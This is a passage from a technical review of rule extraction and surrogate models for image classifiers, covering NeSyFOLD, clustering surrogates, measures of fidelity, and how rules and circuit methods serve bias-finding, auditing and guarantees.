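| 2 (bathroom, bedroom) | 97 | 89 (52) | 93 (28) | 93 (12) |
| 3 (the same plus kitchen) | 94 | 82 (118) | 85 (49) | 87 (16) |
| 3 (desert road, forest road, street) | 96 | – (127) | 94 (26) | 92 (7) |
| 3 (desert road, driveway, highway) | 89 | – (176) | 83 (60) | 82 (23) |
| 5 (indoor scenes) | 85 | 65 (171) | 67 (131) | 70 (30) |
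| 10 (indoor scenes) | 70 | 39 (208) | 46 (131) | 49 (65) |
| 43 (traffic signs) | 98 | 73 (626) | 75 (418) | 85 (99) |

The accuracy of NeSyFOLD's rules falls from 92% on two classes to 42% on ten, along with their fidelity. These rule sets are short enough to read, so for ten indoor scenes the pessimistic argument seems to apply to rules about filters too. But the number of classes can't be the only cause, because fidelity is much higher on 43 types of traffic sign than on ten types of room. The ten-room network classified only 70% of images correctly. Because its features were poor, Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules from only the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident, or about 400 per class. A CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy might be easier to imitate, but neither group tested one.

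#### Rounding during training

The rules round each filter's output to "on" or "off", so a filter that barely passes its threshold counts the same as one that far exceeds it. This discards information that the network uses. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this rounding the root cause of the accuracy loss. They address it by training the network so that its filters are nearly on or off before the rounding.

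Each class gets a fixed number of filters, either those with the largest total response to its training images or a random selection. For an image of that class, these filters have a target of 1 and all others a target of 0. Each filter's actual value is σ(*r* − *t*), where *r* is its response to the image, *t* is its threshold and σ is the same sigmoid function that soft decision trees use. Training then minimises

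total loss = *α* × classification loss + *β* × sparsity loss,

where the sparsity loss measures how far the filter values are from their targets, and *α* and *β* set the balance. A response one unit above the threshold gives 0.73, and one four units above gives 0.98, so training pushes responses away from the threshold in both directions.

The new method improved accuracy by 9% on average over NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp on the same data, and made the rule sets 53% smaller. Its accuracy came within 3% of the original network's. Rounding therefore seems to explain much of the earlier loss, although the network has to learn under an extra constraint. The method can't improve the explanation of a trained network that someone doesn't want to change.

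### A clustering surrogate for CIFAR-10

A surrogate from 2020 shows how much of a CIFAR-10 network's behaviour a compact summary of its features can preserve. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, imitated a ResNet-56 by comparing activations, so their surrogate is not a rule set:

1. Choose four layers, from the start of the network to near its end.
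2. For each layer, train an encoder that compresses the activations for an image into 20 numbers, and sort the training images into 15 clusters.
3. Record the share of each class among the training images in every cluster.
4. For a new image, calculate the probability that it belongs to each cluster, and average the clusters' class shares using these probabilities as weights.
5. Average the results from the four layers and choose the class with the highest value.

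Suppose one layer assigns an image to a cluster that is 90% horses with probability 0.8 and to a cluster that is 40% horses with probability 0.2. The layer's estimate for "horse" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

The surrogate was 84.5% accurate, compared with 86.9% for the network, and its fidelity was 92.3%. Liu and Arık also tried a harder task, the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. On that task the network's accuracy was 59% and the surrogate's was 51%, with the surrogate's fidelity at only 61%.

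Sixty clusters are therefore enough to reproduce most of this CIFAR-10 network's labels. The rules of Boutay and colleagues matched their teacher network's label on 52% of test images, but those rules started from pixels and patches, whereas here the network has already done most of the processing before the clustering begins. Clusters from the first layer group images by colour and outline, and one of them contains both a cat and a frog. Clusters from the last layer mostly contain a single class, so that layer probably accounts for most of the agreement.

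The encoder decides which cluster an image belongs to, so a reader can't check why it belongs there. The explanation consists of training images that the surrogate treats as similar. In 316 trials, 18 people chose which of 12 images, three from each of four sources, looked most like a CIFAR-100 test image. They picked one of the surrogate's images 130 times and one of the nearest neighbours in the network's final features 56 times. This shows that the examples look similar to people, but not that the network relied on the same similarity.

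### Whether the filters have single meanings

A rule's condition, such as "bathtub", is computed by many layers that the rule does not describe. In NeSyFOLD, the rules replace only the last three of VGG16's 16 layers, and a Neural-Backed Decision Tree replaces only the final layer of its network. Critics can therefore object that the rules are readable only because they leave the opaque computation to the layers that produce their conditions.

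The objection would matter less if every filter reliably detected one thing. Some of the filters that Townsend and colleagues examined come close. Three of the filters for streets respond to walls, cars and crowds, and filters for desert roads respond to cliffs, bends and patches of grass. Others were hard to name. One was labelled "grey" because several of its images had large grey areas. The images for another had something in the centre, but it was a car in two, a lake in one and planks of wood in one. Townsend and colleagues suggest that such a filter may respond to a regularity that people have no word for.

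NeSyFOLD assumes that a filter can have several meanings. To test the names given to filters, Padalkar and colleagues looked at the part of each image that a filter responded to, and counted the name as correct if at least one of the listed objects was visible there. Widening the margin made the names longer and raised the share of correct ones. The increase is partly due to the scoring, because "cabinets, door" counts as correct if either object is visible. Filters trained with Elite BackProp had shorter names that were correct more often, so training can make filters more specific.

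Even fairly good names become unreliable when a rule combines several. If each name fits an image 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all the names in a four-name rule fit only 66% of the time. The fidelity score does not include these errors because it compares the rules with the network and ignores the names.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, gives a general reason why single units are hard to name. A network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units, so one unit takes part in several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders try to separate the features by describing each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a much larger set.

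*Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies the idea of sparse features to rules, again using FOLD-SE-M, by turning on-off concept units in a transformer into short logic programs. The reported accuracy is 5.14% better than a standard vision transformer's. Since their accuracies differ, the two models must disagree on some images, so the new model is a different classifier with readable final steps rather than a faithful account of the original.

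Training can also make the rules shorter without making the network easier to understand. If the 2025 method of Padalkar and colleagues met its targets perfectly and no two classes shared a filter, a rule such as "IF filter 17 is on THEN kitchen" would be enough for a whole class. The rule is simple because the filter already separates kitchens from the other classes, and it doesn't explain how the network recognises a kitchen. Rules that combine several filters, such as "crowd but no grass", explain more because they describe at least one step between the features and the label.

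### Building a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues against surrogates altogether in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*. A surrogate that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary. Any other surrogate is sometimes wrong about the network. If it agrees with the network on 90% of cases, 10% of its explanations are wrong, so people can't rely on the explanations or, in turn, on the network. Rudin concludes that for important decisions, developers should use a model that people can read directly.

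Liu and Arık's surrogate has 92.3% fidelity, so it gives a different label from the network on 770 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Anyone with access to the network can find these images by running both models, and can then discard the surrogate's explanations for them. That leaves the images unexplained, and they may well be the ones people most need explained.

Training rules directly, instead of imitating a network, is practical where readable models perform well. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) did this in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, using a model whose layers behave like "and" and "or". Gradient descent can train the model like a neural network, and a program can then read logical rules from its weights. An extended version requires exactly one class to apply to each example. Baugh and colleagues report that these models perform similarly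 to neural networks, including on a task with 200 classes that the rule learner FastLAS could not handle.

No comparable result exists for photographs with pixels as inputs. A single axis-aligned tree is about 30% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the logic gate networks that reach 86% are far too large to read. A fully readable CIFAR-10 classifier would make many more errors.

NeSyFOLD is intended as a compromise in which the convolutional layers and the rules together replace the original network. The rules then make the decisions, so they should be judged on their accuracy and on whether the filter names are right, rather than on their agreement with the original. People can also edit such a model. Padalkar and colleagues propose adding a "beach" class by writing a rule that requires sand and water, without retraining the network, though they have not tested this.

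Replacing the network is not always an option. A company may already use it, and an auditor or a person affected by its decisions needs to know how that network behaves. A readable model trained on the same photographs would not reveal a bias in the one that made the decision. Townsend and colleagues add that designing models for explanation narrows the range of solutions searched, which may make it harder to discover something new from them. Rudin's argument is therefore much weaker for examining an existing model than for choosing a new one.

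### Matching labels for different reasons

A surrogate can explain its network wrongly even where their labels agree, so comparing labels doesn't reveal every error. Suppose a network recognises ships by their hulls, and its surrogate has the rule "IF water THEN ship". If 97% of the ship photographs show water, the rule matches the network on nearly all of them. It would still mislead anyone who wanted to know how the network labels a ship in a dry dock, where the hull is visible but there is no water.

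Hemker and colleagues point out that correlated inputs allow different rule sets to match the same network about equally well. In their results on the MAGIC dataset, RIPPER matched the network on 91.9% of examples with 152 rules, and CGXPLAIN matched it on 91.5% with seven. Despite their similar fidelity, the two rule sets would give a reader very different explanations of the network. Some methods even produce different rules for the same network when only the random starting point changes. CGXPLAIN gives the same rules every time, which makes it easier to use but does not prove that the rules are right.

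To measure whether two models rely on the same inputs, Hemker and colleagues rank the inputs by importance for each model and calculate the rank-biased overlap of the two lists:

overlap = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d* − 1) × *A*(*d*),

where the sum runs over list positions *d*, *A*(*d*) is the share of inputs that the top *d* places of both lists have in common, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1. A small *p* gives more weight to the top places. For long lists, identical rankings score 1. If only the first two inputs have swapped places, the score is *p*, because the lists differ at position one and agree from position two onward.

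CGXPLAIN's overlap with the network was 10% to 20% higher than ECLAIRE's. But the network's ranking of inputs comes from SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributes to individual predictions. Sawant and Krejčí warn that both methods can be unreliable when inputs depend on one another. The overlap measure is therefore least trustworthy for dependent inputs, which are also the reason it is needed.

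Changing the network's features is a more direct test. Hada and colleagues used their tree to predict which feature changes would make the network give a particular label. At each split, the tree computes a weighted sum of features, which are never negative. Setting all features with positive weights to zero and those with negative weights to a small positive value makes the sum negative and sends every image down the same branch. Combining these changes along a path sends every image to the same leaf.

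They then made the same changes inside VGG16 and used its remaining layers to compute the label. The labels mostly changed as the tree predicted, even when the aim was to label all images as one class. Each such change depended on about 200 of the 8,192 features. Some attempts to prevent a particular label failed on a few images, but this is still much stronger evidence than matching labels because it shows that the network's output depends on the features in the tree. Researchers could run the same test on filter rules by switching off the filters in a rule.

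### How much fidelity different uses need

#### Finding a bias

A surrogate with modest fidelity can still suggest where a network might go wrong. In the 16-leaf tree of Hada and colleagues, many classes share a branch because of their surroundings. Ships, killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs share one branch, and aircraft, buses and sports cars share another. Goldfish are far from the other sea animals, probably because the training photographs show them in bowls. From these groupings, Hada and colleagues infer that the network might misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road.

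People can check this with photographs of eagles on roads, without relying further on the tree. A false lead wastes some time but does little other harm. Padalkar and colleagues also recommend their rules for finding biases, since the rules at the top of the list cover the most images and show the main distinctions between classes. An expert could then change the training data to correct a bias.

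Using a rule set to conclude that a network has no bias requires much higher fidelity than using it to conclude that the network has one. If a bias affects 1% of images and the surrogate disagrees with the network on 8%, all the affected images could be among that 8%, so a rule set that shows no bias is weak evidence that the network has none.

#### Auditing decisions

An auditor usually wants to know how often a network follows an acceptable rule, or why it made a particular decision. For the first question, the fidelity of each rule is more informative than the average fidelity over all images. A surrogate could match a network on 95% of images and still fail on half of a class that makes up 2% of them. To show that fewer than 1% of decisions depend on some feature, an auditor would need a surrogate with over 99% fidelity, or a direct test of that feature in the network.

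Townsend and colleagues suggest that explainability matters most when a model advises someone, such as a doctor, who must justify decisions to others, and that accuracy can take priority in fully automated tasks without such accountability. But a clear explanation that gives the wrong reason would mislead the doctor, which is worse than having no explanation. People who must defend individual decisions need explanations that are both readable and faithful to the model in each case.

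Local rules suit that purpose better than a global rule set. Fidex, the local half of the method in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, can build one for any image. A rule for "happy" faces covers 27 training images and has conditions on pixels at the ends of the mouth and on the teeth, which are plausible grounds for the label. But a rule that covers so few images is little help in explaining other faces, and it doesn't prove that the network used those pixels.

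Some local rules apply much more widely. One of the dark-spot rules for cracks in buildings covers 4,549 training images, over a quarter of those with cracks. An auditor could use it to find out whether the network also labels stains and shadows as cracks. *Fidex and FidexGlo* similarly suggests looking for faulty strategies in the rules and adding training examples to counteract them.

#### Guaranteeing behaviour

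A guarantee has to hold for every possible input, so even perfect agreement on a test set does not provide one. If a surrogate matched its network on all 10,000 test images, one could be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 0.03% of similar photographs. That figure would not apply to unusual photographs or images altered to deceive the network.

Converting the network exactly into a tree preserves all its decisions, but the tree is far too large for people to read. A program might be able to check it, and Burkhardt and colleagues also had automatic checks in mind for their long formulas. People who need a guarantee could instead let readable rules make the decisions. With NeSyFOLD, this would guarantee which decision follows from a given set of on and off filters, but not that the "bathtub" filter responds only to bathtubs.

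#### Research on circuits

Researchers who study circuits look for the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí describe this work as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into components, hypothesize what each one does, and test the hypothesis by changing or replacing activations while the network runs. If the network does not respond as expected, they revise the hypothesis. These tests resemble the feature changes of Hada and colleagues, and they address the problem that a surrogate can match a network's labels for different reasons.

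Much of this research concerns language models. A standard example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and uses what came after it to predict the next one. After reading "Aunt Sally" and then "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The induction head explains one behaviour in detail but not everything the model does, and an equivalent circuit in a CIFAR-10 network would likewise explain only part of that network's behaviour.

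Circuit studies also replace layers that are hard to read with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret. A transcoder is in effect a surrogate for those layers, so researchers have to check its fidelity too.

Circuit methods seem better than rules for confirming a suspected bias, because they test the network itself, though a rule set is often an easier way to spot a possible bias. In an audit of all decisions, circuits can describe one mechanism accurately but leave most of the network undescribed, whereas short global rules cover all decisions but lose accuracy. Circuit methods don't provide guarantees either, because an experiment on selected inputs can't rule out different behaviour on others.
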